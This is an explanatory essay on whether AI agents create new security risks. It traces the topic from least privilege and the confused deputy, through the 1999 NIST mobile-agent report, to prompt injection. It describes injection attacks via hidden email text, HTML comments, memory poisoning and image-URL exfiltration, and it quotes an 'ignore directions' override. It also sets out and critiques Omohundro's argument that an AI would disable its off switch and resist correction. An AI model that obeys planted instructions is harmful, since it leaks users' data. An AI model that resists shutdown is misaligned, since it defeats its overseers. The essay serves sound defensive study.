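# Whether agency in AI systems creates distinct security risks

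## What an AI agent is and what would make its risks distinct

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model, now usually a large language model, chooses actions, carries them out through software tools, observes the results and repeats until the task is done. People use agents to write code, browse the web, answer customers and sort email, and give them access to files, accounts and networks to do so. Security specialists disagree about whether this creates new kinds of risk. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, argues that agents pose security problems fundamentally different from those of traditional software or a language model on its own. The security practitioner Adam Caudill (2026) thinks many of the supposedly new risks are old ones under new names. For example, he equates the "non-human identity" that vendors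 now sell protection for with the familiar service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person.

### The action loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes how the cycle runs in Codex, the company's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model (Bolin calls it the harness), assembles a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, a note on permissions, the folder the agent is working in and, at the end, the user's request. All the text the model receives at a given moment is its context. The model processes the context and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to print the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output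 to the context and sends the whole text back to the model, so the next action can depend on what the file contains. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user with no tool call. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

The model only produces text. The scaffold acts on that text to change files or send emails, so a limit built into the scaffold can hold regardless of what the model produces. Tool output is harder to control because it joins the same context as the instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, traces the basic weakness of agents to the model processing trusted instructions and untrusted data as one stream. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role, and the developer's instructions outrank the user's, but the label only indicates how much weight the model should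 give the item and can't stop the model from acting on it.

Kim and colleagues divide tools into retrieval tools (search the web, read a file) and execution tools (write a file, send an email, run a command). The context serves as working memory during a session, and when it gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Many agents also save notes and preferences for later sessions. Permissions determine what a tool call can access. In Codex, some permissions are only instructions in the prompt, such as when to ask the user before running a command. Others are limits on file and network access enforced by a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs). The sandbox covers only the agent's own command-line tool, so external tools that the user adds have to enforce their own limits.

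Agency in AI systems is a matter of degree. Kim and colleagues grade systems on seven scales, including how much they rely on outside data, who sets the order of the steps, what actions they can take and how long their memory lasts. A simple chatbot ranks lowest on all seven. It is a standalone model, meaning a language model that answers in text without tools, lasting memory or an action loop.

### Basic security terms

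In its security glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as every point on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. Kim and colleagues observe that a simple chatbot has only one path, from the user's input to the model's answer. An agent's attack surface also includes web pages, documents, tool descriptions, stored memory and sometimes other agents.

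NIST describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that represents both the attack and the defence of a system. In practice, a threat model specifies who the attacker is, what the attacker controls and which parts the defender trusts. Kim and colleagues group attackers on agents by their access. An external attacker can only plant content that the agent may later read, a user-level attacker can type into the agent directly, and an internal attacker can reach the model or the memory. They consider the external attacker the most constrained and also highly realistic.

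Defenders protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, which NIST defines as US law does. Confidentiality means keeping to authorised restrictions on who may see information. Integrity means guarding against improper changes or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. A mailbox loses confidentiality if a stranger reads it, integrity if the stranger rewrites the messages, and availability if the owner can no longer open it.

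### Five meanings of "distinct"

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST asked companies and researchers which risks of agents are "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems". "Distinct" can mean at least five things, and people who disagree about agents often have different meanings in mind.

A risk may be distinct because it gives attackers a new point of entry. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, cited tools that run on third-party servers. The tool's operator can change what it returns after the customer has approved it, and the result goes directly into the model's context.

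An attack may also work by a new mechanism. The main candidate is prompt injection, in which a model follows text supplied as data as though it were an instruction. It resembles the well-known SQL injection attack, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Database engineers have a dependable way to keep commands and data apart, but developers of language models do not have one yet.

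Other risks predate agents but have larger consequences in them. Anthropic concedes that prompt injection is not new, but says the stakes are higher with agents because a manipulated agent takes a bad action, where a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, similarly argue that an injection which produces misleading text in a chat can lead to unauthorised code execution in an agent, and they state that the risks they survey are not exclusive to agents. Even Kim and colleagues, who emphasise fundamental difference, cover risks that are either unique to agents or "significantly amplified" in them. Much of what is claimed to be new is probably an amplified form of an existing risk.

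An agent may also cause harm without an attacker. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent without email access sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters it is allowed to read. Neither case involves a break-in or a failed permission check. Anthropic argues that the standard US definition of a security incident, which requires an act "without lawful authority", does not fit such cases. Faulty conventional programs also do damage without an attacker, and one of Anthropic's own examples, an agent that deletes too many emails because the request was ambiguous, looks much like an ordinary misunderstanding. It is harder to find a conventional equivalent for the calendar case, because a conventional program without email access does not come up with another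 channel.

The last possibility is that established defences fail. The usual test case is least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the permissions the task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that this rule is hard to apply to agents because there is no fixed program whose needs someone could list in advance, and no developer to write the list, only a user who types a request in plain language and may know nothing about security. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that permissions that look harmless when reviewed one at a time can be harmful in combination, since an agent may read one system's output, write to another and trigger a third. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the search company Perplexity, attributes the difficulty to the fact that engineers designed many existing mechanisms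 for narrow and largely predictable software.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents, each of which violated a principle that long predates agents, that sensitive information must not flow to untrusted places. This evidence suggests that the principles still hold, but it has become difficult to turn them into rules for a system whose task changes with each request. An Android app, by comparison, does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the necessary permissions when the user installs it.

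The meanings are independent, since an existing control can stop an attack that enters by a new route. The same experts can therefore consistently hold both positions in the dispute. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agencies from five countries warn of risks specific to agents but also advise organisations to manage them within existing security frameworks, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems".

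### What to compare an agent with

One way to test whether an agent's risks are new is to imagine replacing it with an ordinary program that has the same permissions. In one scenario from the Australian guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and an attacker who compromises a minor connected tool gains all of that access. A conventional workflow program with the same excessive access would have exposed the company to much the same loss, so the problem is the permissions. In another scenario from the guidance, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. A conventional update program with the same file-system rights could not have acted on the second request.

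The other substitution keeps the model and removes everything around it. If the standalone model already shows the problem when it answers in text, the tools and the loop did not create it, though they may have made it worse. The two tests can give opposite answers. Prompt injection is new when an agent is compared with an ordinary program, which does not follow instructions in the text it displays, but inherited when the agent is compared with the standalone model, which can be manipulated in the same way. The risks most plausibly due to agency itself are those that neither substitute reproduces.

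*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) shows why it is worth comparing agents with both stateless models and ordinary software. Chu names three properties of attacks on agents that have no analogue in stateless models: harm can arise from a combination of individually authorised actions, an attack can bypass a defence placed at one component, and a payload can lie dormant for weeks. All three follow fairly directly from adding tools and memory to a model. The claim that they are new is weaker when agents are compared with ordinary software, where dormant malicious code and attacks that chain several legitimate functions are already familiar.

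Few organisations would give a conventional program the permissions they give an agent, because a program with a fixed function seldom needs them. Comparing the two with equal permissions therefore overlooks one way in which agency could matter, which is that organisations tend to grant broader access when a task is open-ended.

A human employee is a useful third baseline. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likens an agent to a customer-support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. The comparison helps in deciding which controls an agent should have, and it also reveals controls that nobody wrote down. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) discusses an attack in which an AI assistant at Meta performed a series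 of permitted operations for a stranger who wanted to reroute a celebrity's recovery email. A human support worker might have sensed that something was wrong and refused. The analogy is weaker as an explanation of why attacks succeed. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that phishing exploits human inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical property of language models.

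### One email, four systems

An attacker could send an office worker an ordinary-looking message that also contains white text on a white background, instructing any AI assistant to collect employees' names and addresses from the mailbox and send them to an outside address. OpenAI has published a real email from 2025 with a similar aim, which disguised its instructions as a routine compliance step instead of hiding them. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

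(a) The worker pastes the message, including the hidden passage, into a standalone model and asks for a summary. If the model follows the passage, the attacker gains some influence over the summary, which may be false or include an instruction for the worker to send the list. The attacker sees none of the worker's data and depends on a person both to paste the text and to act on the result. The mechanism is new compared with an ordinary mail program, but the consequence is small.

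(b) The worker uses an assistant that can retrieve mail but cannot act. This gives the attacker a new point of entry, because sending a message is enough to put it within the model's reach, without anyone pasting it in. The context may also hold other, private messages, although the answer still goes only to the worker. Whether the assistant really "cannot act" depends on the software that displays its answers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on ChatGPT in which the application loaded an invisible image from the attacker's server, and the image's web address contained the user's data. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

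(c) The agent can also send mail. OpenAI's engineers say that an attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Retrieval already supplied the source, and the send function supplies the sink. The attacker can now obtain the list directly, or have the agent write to colleagues in the worker's name. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using legitimate authority that they themselves lack. The same mechanism exists in the standalone model, but its consequences are larger here. It does not exist in a mail-forwarding script with the same rights, because the wording of an incoming email does not rewrite the script's rules. Least privilege helps only in part, because the agent needs to send mail for its job, but a conventional list of approved recipients would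 stop the theft. The power to send mail also makes harm possible without an attacker, for instance if the agent misreads a request and mails a confidential file to the wrong client.

(d) The agent also keeps memory. The hidden passage can now tell it to record that the worker always wants all staff correspondence copied to the outside address. Deleting the email no longer helps, because the instruction is stored separately and can take effect in unrelated sessions. In the ChatGPT attack, text planted in the application's "Memories" feature caused every later conversation to be sent to the attacker's server. Memory gives attackers another point of entry and also weakens an established defence, the filtering of incoming text. As Anthropic explains, the filter let the text through long before the agent acts on it, and the action then looks like normal work based on trusted notes. A malicious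 forwarding rule in an ordinary mailbox is similar and also keeps working unnoticed for months, but an intruder normally has to get into the account to set one up, whereas here sending an email may be enough.

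## 1975 to 2022: agents in computer security and in AI research

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) distinguishes two common meanings of "agent": anyone who acts, and someone who acts in place of another person with that person's permission. Computer security researchers mostly studied agents in the second sense, because a program that works for someone needs part of that person's authority and can misuse it. AI researchers were more interested in how a system chooses its actions. The two fields had little contact for decades, and each worked on problems that the other mostly did not study.

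### Least privilege

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on preventing unauthorised use of stored information. It set out the principle of least privilege, which aims to limit the damage from honest mistakes, Trojan horses (hostile code hidden in useful programs) and intruders who pose as legitimate users. Because the defender doesn't have to guess which of these will happen, the principle applies to an AI agent that misreads a request as well as to one that an attacker manipulates.

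Several terms in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describe problems that have come back with AI agents. *Confinement* means letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing them. Mailbox owners need this from an assistant that reads their mail. A *prescript* is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is necessary. Coding agents that ask their users before running a command apply such a rule.

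The glossary also describes two ways to control access. An *access control list* belongs to an object, such as a file, and lists everyone who may use it. A *capability* is an unforgeable ticket that gives its holder the right to use the object named on it. This difference determines whether a program can be tricked in the way Norm Hardy described thirteen years later.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about events around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that turns users' code into something the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about which language features people used in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible, the engineers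 gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them. The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler's permission was enough.

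Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there, and that part of the compiler predated the name SYSX. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct until the engineers added the home files license, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

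Least privilege only partly solves the problem. The compiler's license was broader than necessary, and permission to write only to STAT would have saved the billing records. But a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler's privileges could not be narrowed further because it needs to write to STAT to do its work.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the company that installed it, and had no way to indicate which one a given request relied on. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority did not involve files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which work like tickets. The company gives the compiler a ticket for STAT, and the user gives it a ticket for the debugging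 file. A user who has no ticket for BILL cannot pass one on, and knowing the file's name does not give access to it.

Security researchers call the underlying condition *ambient authority*. A program has ambient authority when its permissions apply automatically to every request it makes, without the program specifying which permission to use. *Confused Deputy*, a lecture from the University of Texas, attributes the compiler's failure to too much ambient authority. In the lecture's version, the compiler could already write to the billing file, and its debugging output went to a fixed place until its developers let users choose the file. In Hardy's version, the choice of file came first and the extra permission later. Either change looks harmless by itself, so a reviewer who examines only the latest change can easily miss the danger.

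An AI agent with access to someone's mailbox has ambient authority in this sense. If a stranger's email leads it to request a private document, the mail server receives a valid request from an authorised program. Capabilities would help, since the owner could hand over tickets only for the documents and recipients that a task involves, but they would probably help less than they did at Tymshare. The compiler's programmers knew whose authority they meant to use at each point where it wrote a file, and lacked only a way to express this. A language model chooses its tool calls while the agent is running, after reading text from the owner and from strangers. A ticket the agent needs for its job still works when a stranger's text has prompted the call.

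### Mobile agents and the NIST report of 1999

In the 1990s developers began to build software agents that moved between computers. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), published as NIST Special Publication 800-19, describes the risks. It defines a software agent as a program that can exercise a person's or organisation's authority, work autonomously toward a goal, and meet and interact with other agents. This definition combines both common meanings of "agent". A mobile agent could also suspend itself on one computer, travel over the network with its code and data, and resume on another. A shopper could, for example, send one to compare prices on several vendors' machines, then disconnect while it worked. Supporters also hoped to reduce network traffic by sending a small program to a large body of data.

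Jansen and Karygiannis sort the threats by who attacks whom. The "platform" is the host computer environment in which an agent runs.

| Class of threat | Examples from 1999 | Closest match for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent against platform | A visiting agent poses as an authorised one, reads data without permission or uses up the machine's resources | A coding agent exceeds its permissions on the user's computer |
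| Agent against agent | An agent poses as a known vendor to obtain card numbers, floods another agent with messages or denies having made a deal | One AI agent impersonates another or sends it false information |
| Platform against agent | The host reads the agent's trade secrets, alters its results or changes a "sell" message to "buy" | A third-party tool server returns altered results, although it usually cannot read or rewrite the agent itself |
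| Outsiders against platform | A remote attacker breaks into the host, or copies an agent's purchase order and replays it | An attacker breaks into the server that runs the agent |

NIST's 1999 report on mobile agents did not present most of these threats as new. It noted that many have counterparts in conventional systems, such as the danger of running a program from an unknown floppy disk, and that mobile agents mainly broadened their scale. Anthropic took a similar view of prompt injection in its 2026 reply to NIST. NIST had therefore already described agents as enlarging old threats in 1999, and it still treated them as a subject that needed its own analysis.

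Jansen and Karygiannis could draw on well-established methods for protecting the platform. Besides sandboxes, these included safe interpreters, which refuse harmful commands or replace them with harmless ones, and digital signatures, which confirm who produced or approved the code and that nobody has changed it since. They warn that many users had come to mistake a signature for proof that software was safe. A more ambitious technique, proof-carrying code, requires an agent's author to supply a mathematical proof that the program has certain safety properties. The platform checks the proof before running the agent.

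Protecting the agent from its host was much harder. The host executes every instruction, so it can read any unencrypted data the agent carries and change what the agent computes. Most proposed defences could detect tampering but not prevent it. In one scheme, each host signs the results it adds and links them to the earlier ones, so that a later host cannot change them undetected. Another scheme sends out several copies of the agent and compares their results. Researchers had also begun to look for ways to run an encrypted function on a host that could not read it, but the techniques were not ready for general use.

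The report's most practical advice was to divide the work between two agents. A "window shopping" agent with no power to spend money could travel from vendor to vendor, and a second agent on a trusted machine could complete the purchase and sign for it. If a hostile host captured the first agent, the owner would lose little. This division applies the principle of least privilege to agents, and it works equally well for an AI agent that reads untrusted web pages.

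Some of the 1999 threats have almost no counterpart now, because AI agents usually stay on one system and exchange messages with remote services instead of moving between computers. There is little need, for example, for a signed record of the computers an agent has visited. Agents still depend on a host, but in a different way. A company that uses a language model on a vendor's servers has to trust the vendor with everything in the agent's context.

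A bigger difference is how an agent can go wrong. In the NIST report, an agent does harm because its author wrote hostile or faulty code, because someone altered its code or data, or because another party deceived it. A deceived agent might send payment details to a false vendor, but it would still be following the purchasing procedure its programmers had written, which the vendor's message could not change. With prompt injection, an attacker's text can give the agent a different procedure without changing its code, so a signature on the code would still be valid.

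The closest equivalent in the report is a defence called state appraisal, in which a platform checks an agent's stored data for signs of tampering before deciding what privileges to grant. Its developers conceded that it might not always be possible to tell normal results from deceptive ones. Checking an AI agent's saved notes for planted instructions is a similar but harder problem, because the notes are in ordinary language and can contain almost anything.

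NIST withdrew the report on 1 August 2018, along with ten other old publications, and said it would not revise or replace them. It explained that computing environments had become significantly more complex than the one the report dealt with. NIST did not say the analysis was mistaken, and most of the table above still makes sense.

### What AI researchers meant by an agent

The standard AI textbook of the 1990s, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defined an agent broadly, as anything that can be viewed as sensing an environment and acting on it (quoted in Franklin and Graesser). The textbook's ideal is a *rational* agent, which picks the action with the best expected outcome given what it has observed. If U(s) is the value of an outcome s, and P(s | a) is the probability of that outcome after action a, this is the action with the highest sum of P(s | a) × U(s) over all outcomes. The definition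 doesn't restrict U, so an agent can be perfectly rational while pursuing a pointless or harmful goal.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, tried to bring some order to the term, which they feared would become a "noise" word. They distinguish a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. A system is an agent in the weak sense if it has four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
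- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals instead of only responding to events.

On the stronger notion, researchers also describe or build an agent in terms of states that people normally attribute to each other, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Wooldridge and Jennings class belief and knowledge as attitudes about the world, and desire and intention as pro-attitudes, which guide action. They suggest that a description of an agent needs at least one attitude of each kind. In later lecture slides, Wooldridge associates the weak notion mainly with developers of software agents and the strong notion mainly with AI. The security industry uses "agentic" in a sense close to the weak notion.

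Wooldridge and Jennings take seriously the worry that attributing beliefs to software is a mistake. They cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who showed that one can consistently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that people want it to. This description adds nothing, because everyone knows a simpler mechanical explanation. For a complicated system, though, the mechanical explanation may be too long to use, and describing the system in terms of beliefs and goals may be the best available way to predict what it will do. Whether a system is an agent in this sense depends partly on how well people understand it, so the answer can change even if the system doesn't. Security specialists need a firmer boundary to decide which permissions to grant.

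Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would exclude ordinary programs. They complain that the textbook definition makes every program an agent if its input counts as sensing and its output as acting. Their own definition requires a system to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time, to pursue its own agenda, and to act in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails because it runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again, and because its output does not normally affect its next input. A thermostat qualifies, which they accept as a strange edge case. They also classify computer viruses as a type of software agent, which is one of the few places where the AI literature of the time touched on security.

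Their requirement that actions affect later observations distinguishes a standalone model from an AI agent quite well. A standalone model that answers a question and stops resembles the payroll program, whereas an agent's action loop meets the requirement. The definition does not mention permissions, so a thermostat and a program with access to a bank account are both agents under it, although a security engineer would worry only about the program.

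AI researchers also tended to assume that agents would behave well. Wooldridge and Jennings list *veracity* and *benevolence* among the other attributes discussed. Veracity is the assumption that agents do not knowingly communicate false information. Benevolence is the assumption that their goals do not conflict and that each agent tries to do what it is asked. These assumptions make it easier to study how agents cooperate. The NIST report started from the opposite position and discussed agents that lie about who they are and deliberately spread false information.

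### Goals as a source of risk

Researchers who thought about much more capable AI systems had a different concern. They were interested in *goal-directedness*, the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its choosing actions for their outcomes. In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced system could be dangerous even if its goal was harmless. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that appears in such systems unless their designers explicitly counteract it.

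His main example is a robot built to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), published on his site Self-Aware Systems, he claims that such a robot would resist being turned off unless it were designed very carefully. His reasoning follows from the formula for rational choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot values only winning games and expects to win 100 if it keeps running. A 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before the first game lowers the expected total to 90. Disabling the switch would use up the time needed to win two games, but would raise the expected total to 98. A robot that maximises expected wins would therefore disable the switch, although nobody gave it a goal of self-preservation.

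The same calculation applies to other things that help with many goals. More computing power would improve the robot's chess, so the robot would have a reason to acquire it. Self-Aware Systems adds that a robot that learned about the internet might break into other people's machines to use their processors. It would also resist being changed to play checkers as well as chess, because it would then play less chess. Philosophers call such aims instrumental goals because they are means to something else.

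Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the argument in 2012. He maintained that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a system's goals acceptable. He noted that this does not show how easy it would be to give a system a particular goal in practice.

This is a different danger from the confused deputy. The compiler at Tymshare did whatever a user asked, with permissions the user lacked, whereas Omohundro's robot would be hard to manipulate. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that such systems would protect themselves against intrusion, store their data in several places and defend against deception. Those properties are useful when a system is under attack, but the system would also treat its owner's attempt to correct it as an attack. An engineer who made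 an agent more resistant to outside influence would need a way to keep it open to legitimate correction.

The main objection is that the argument assumes a program can consider much more of the world than it can. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post from Utrecht University, raises this objection using chess programs, whose goals have no meaning outside the search space that their programmers defined. A chess program compares legal moves and evaluates board positions. It cannot consider the power switch or the internet, so it has no reason to protect the switch or exploit the internet. Searching deeper would improve its chess without changing this.

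That seems right about actual chess programs. Omohundro's argument requires his robot to have a model of the world that includes the switch, possible actions that include disabling it, and a goal that it pursues consistently enough for the calculation to matter. This particular worry doesn't apply to a system that lacks any one of these. An AI agent that can run commands on a computer comes much closer than a chess program to having the required actions, and a language model has been trained on plenty of text about computers and switches. It is less clear that such a model pursues any goal consistently enough. In 2022 that was still largely a matter of argument, and evidence from present models came later.

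### Attacks on learned agents

By then AI researchers had experimental evidence of a security weakness in agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that turns each observation into an action or probabilities for different actions. Many policies are neural networks, and researchers already knew that small, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it.

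Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried this kind of attack on policies that played four Atari games. They trained the policies with three learning algorithms and found that policies from all three were vulnerable, though those from two seemed more resistant. An altered image designed against one policy could also disrupt another that had learned the same game. These attacks change the victim's input directly, which is often unrealistic. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot edit the pixels from its camera.

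In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked whether an attacker could succeed just by acting in the same environment as the victim. They used two-player games between simulated robots. In one, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while an opponent tries to block it. Each robot observes its own body and the position of its opponent's joints. The victims were strong policies from earlier research. They had been trained for hundreds of millions of steps against past versions of their opponents, which is supposed to make a policy robust.

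The attacker in these experiments could observe the victim's actions in any number of games but could not inspect its network. The victim's policy stayed fixed, as it normally would after a developer had tested and released it. In a two-player game, the next state depends on what both players do. Because the victim's policy was fixed, its responses became part of the environment, and the attacker faced an ordinary single-player learning problem. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

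In the blocking game, the trained attacker won 86% of the time, against 47% for a normal opponent. It never stood up but fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner by replacing that part of its observation with a fixed value. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the attacker, but a normal opponent now beat it 78% of the time, up from 47%. The attacker had evidently been winning through what the runner observed rather than by being good at blocking.

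Strange behaviour alone did not explain the result. Opponents that moved at random or did nothing won less than 1% of the blocking and sumo games, although they won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts. The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo wrestling between human-like robots, where a player loses by falling, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games when it tried to tackle the kneeling robot, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents. The attacker did much worse in a version with four-legged robots. The researchers attribute this to the attacker having fewer joint positions through which to influence the victim, 15 compared with 24.

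Further training gave only limited protection. Training the runner against the attacker cut that attacker's success rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal opponent. Training against both kinds of opponent mostly avoided this. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the original had. They tripped the runner physically instead of confusing it, which the researchers took as a sign that repeated training might eventually remove the attacks that depend on confusion.

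By the two comparisons from the previous section, this weakness was only partly new. An image classifier that takes no actions has the same underlying weakness, so agency did not create it. But an attacker must supply or alter a classifier's input to fool it, whereas an agent in a shared environment gathers its own observations, and anyone else present can influence them through legal moves. In the blocking game, the attacker had the same rights as any other player, so no access control failed. The main difference from ordinary software is in the repair. A programmer who learns of a bug can usually find and correct the faulty lines, while these researchers had to retrain the policy and then found another attack that worked.

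The experiments also suggest a trade-off that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege does not directly address. The principle would keep information from a program that does not need it, but seeing its opponent both helped the runner in normal games and made it vulnerable to the trained attacker. In 2022 it was unclear how far this applied to agents in real use. The evidence came from simulated games in which one side's win is the other's loss, and a real attacker might not get millions of practice steps against a fixed copy of the victim.

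### New and old in 2022

In early 2022, most of the security problems of agents would have seemed old to an informed reader. The NIST report covered excessive permissions, impersonation, hostile code and tampering with stored data, and traced many of these problems to conventional systems. Hardy had already described a program that misuses its authority at an outsider's request. Adversarial policies had a stronger claim to being new, at least as a practical threat to learned systems, because an opponent could win without breaking a rule and the developers had no faulty line of code to correct. Resistance to shutdown was a serious hypothesis about future systems, with little evidence from systems in use.

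The same reader would probably not have expected the confused deputy problem to return in a much more general form. Hardy's user could choose which file the compiler overwrote, but the compiler would still only compile a program and write its usual output. Gleave's attackers could make a robot fall over but could not give it a new task. Prompt injection would let outsiders give new tasks to language models with tools.

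## 2022 to 2026: prompt injection and the defences against it

Prompt injection is possible because a language model processes instructions and outside text as one stream of tokens (words or parts of words), repeatedly predicting the next one. Training makes the model likely to follow instructions in its prompt, but nothing in the calculation prevents it from treating a sentence on a stranger's web page as an instruction.

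### Direct injection, 2022

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted several examples of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, failing at a simple translation task. The prompt asked for a French translation, but the text to be translated contained an instruction to ignore those directions and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, even when the prompt included a warning about such tricks. A day later the software developer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He considered it a security problem because developers were already selling products that joined their instructions and a customer's text into one string. The same week, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work, and someone soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

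These are direct injections, in which the attacker types into the system. People often confuse them with jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who make this mistake dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model maker, when it threatens their applications and users. GPT-3 had no tools in any of these examples, so the basic mechanism of prompt injection does not depend on agency.

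### Injection through retrieved text, 2023

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) used the term "indirect prompt injection" for an attack in which someone who never interacts with the system directly writes text that the model later retrieves for another user.

The researchers' main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. Users could open it in a browser sidebar, where it read the page they were viewing. The researchers put instructions in a test page's HTML comments, which a browser does not display. In one test, the hidden text told Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. The assistant asked about the user's plans and job, and once it had a name, it urged the user to click a link that contained it. The hidden text had not specified any persuasion technique. Bing Chat's filter normally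 ended a conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it did not block similar text from a web page.

The group also planted comments in a software package to influence GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The attack worked in small examples but much less well in larger applications. For attacks that needed more tools, the researchers built their own GPT-4 application with mock email, a mock address book and simulated web access. A planted email made the application forward the attack to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. Another injection made it fetch new instructions from the attacker's server. These demonstrations showed that the attacks could work, but not how often, and the mock tools were not connected to real accounts.

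The first demonstrations of prompt injection on a widely used product targeted Bing Chat, a chat assistant with search, when multi-step agents were still mostly experimental. A person had to believe Bing Chat's answer or click a link before much harm could occur.

### What tools added

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how an injection can travel through an agent's action loop. The planted text leads to a tool call, the tool changes something outside the model, and the changed state influences the agent's next decision. Kim and colleagues add that an agent's sequence of steps plays the role that code plays in ordinary software. An attacker can corrupt only what passes through a sequence that a developer fixed in advance, but can also redirect one that the model chooses while running.

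*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often prompt injection works. It simulates office, Slack, banking and travel environments with 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. It pairs each task with every attacker goal written for the same environment, such as sending money to the attacker's account. There are 27 of these goals, which gives 629 test cases. Each test puts the attacker's text where the agent has to look to finish its task. Ordinary code then checks, for example, whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got the money. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

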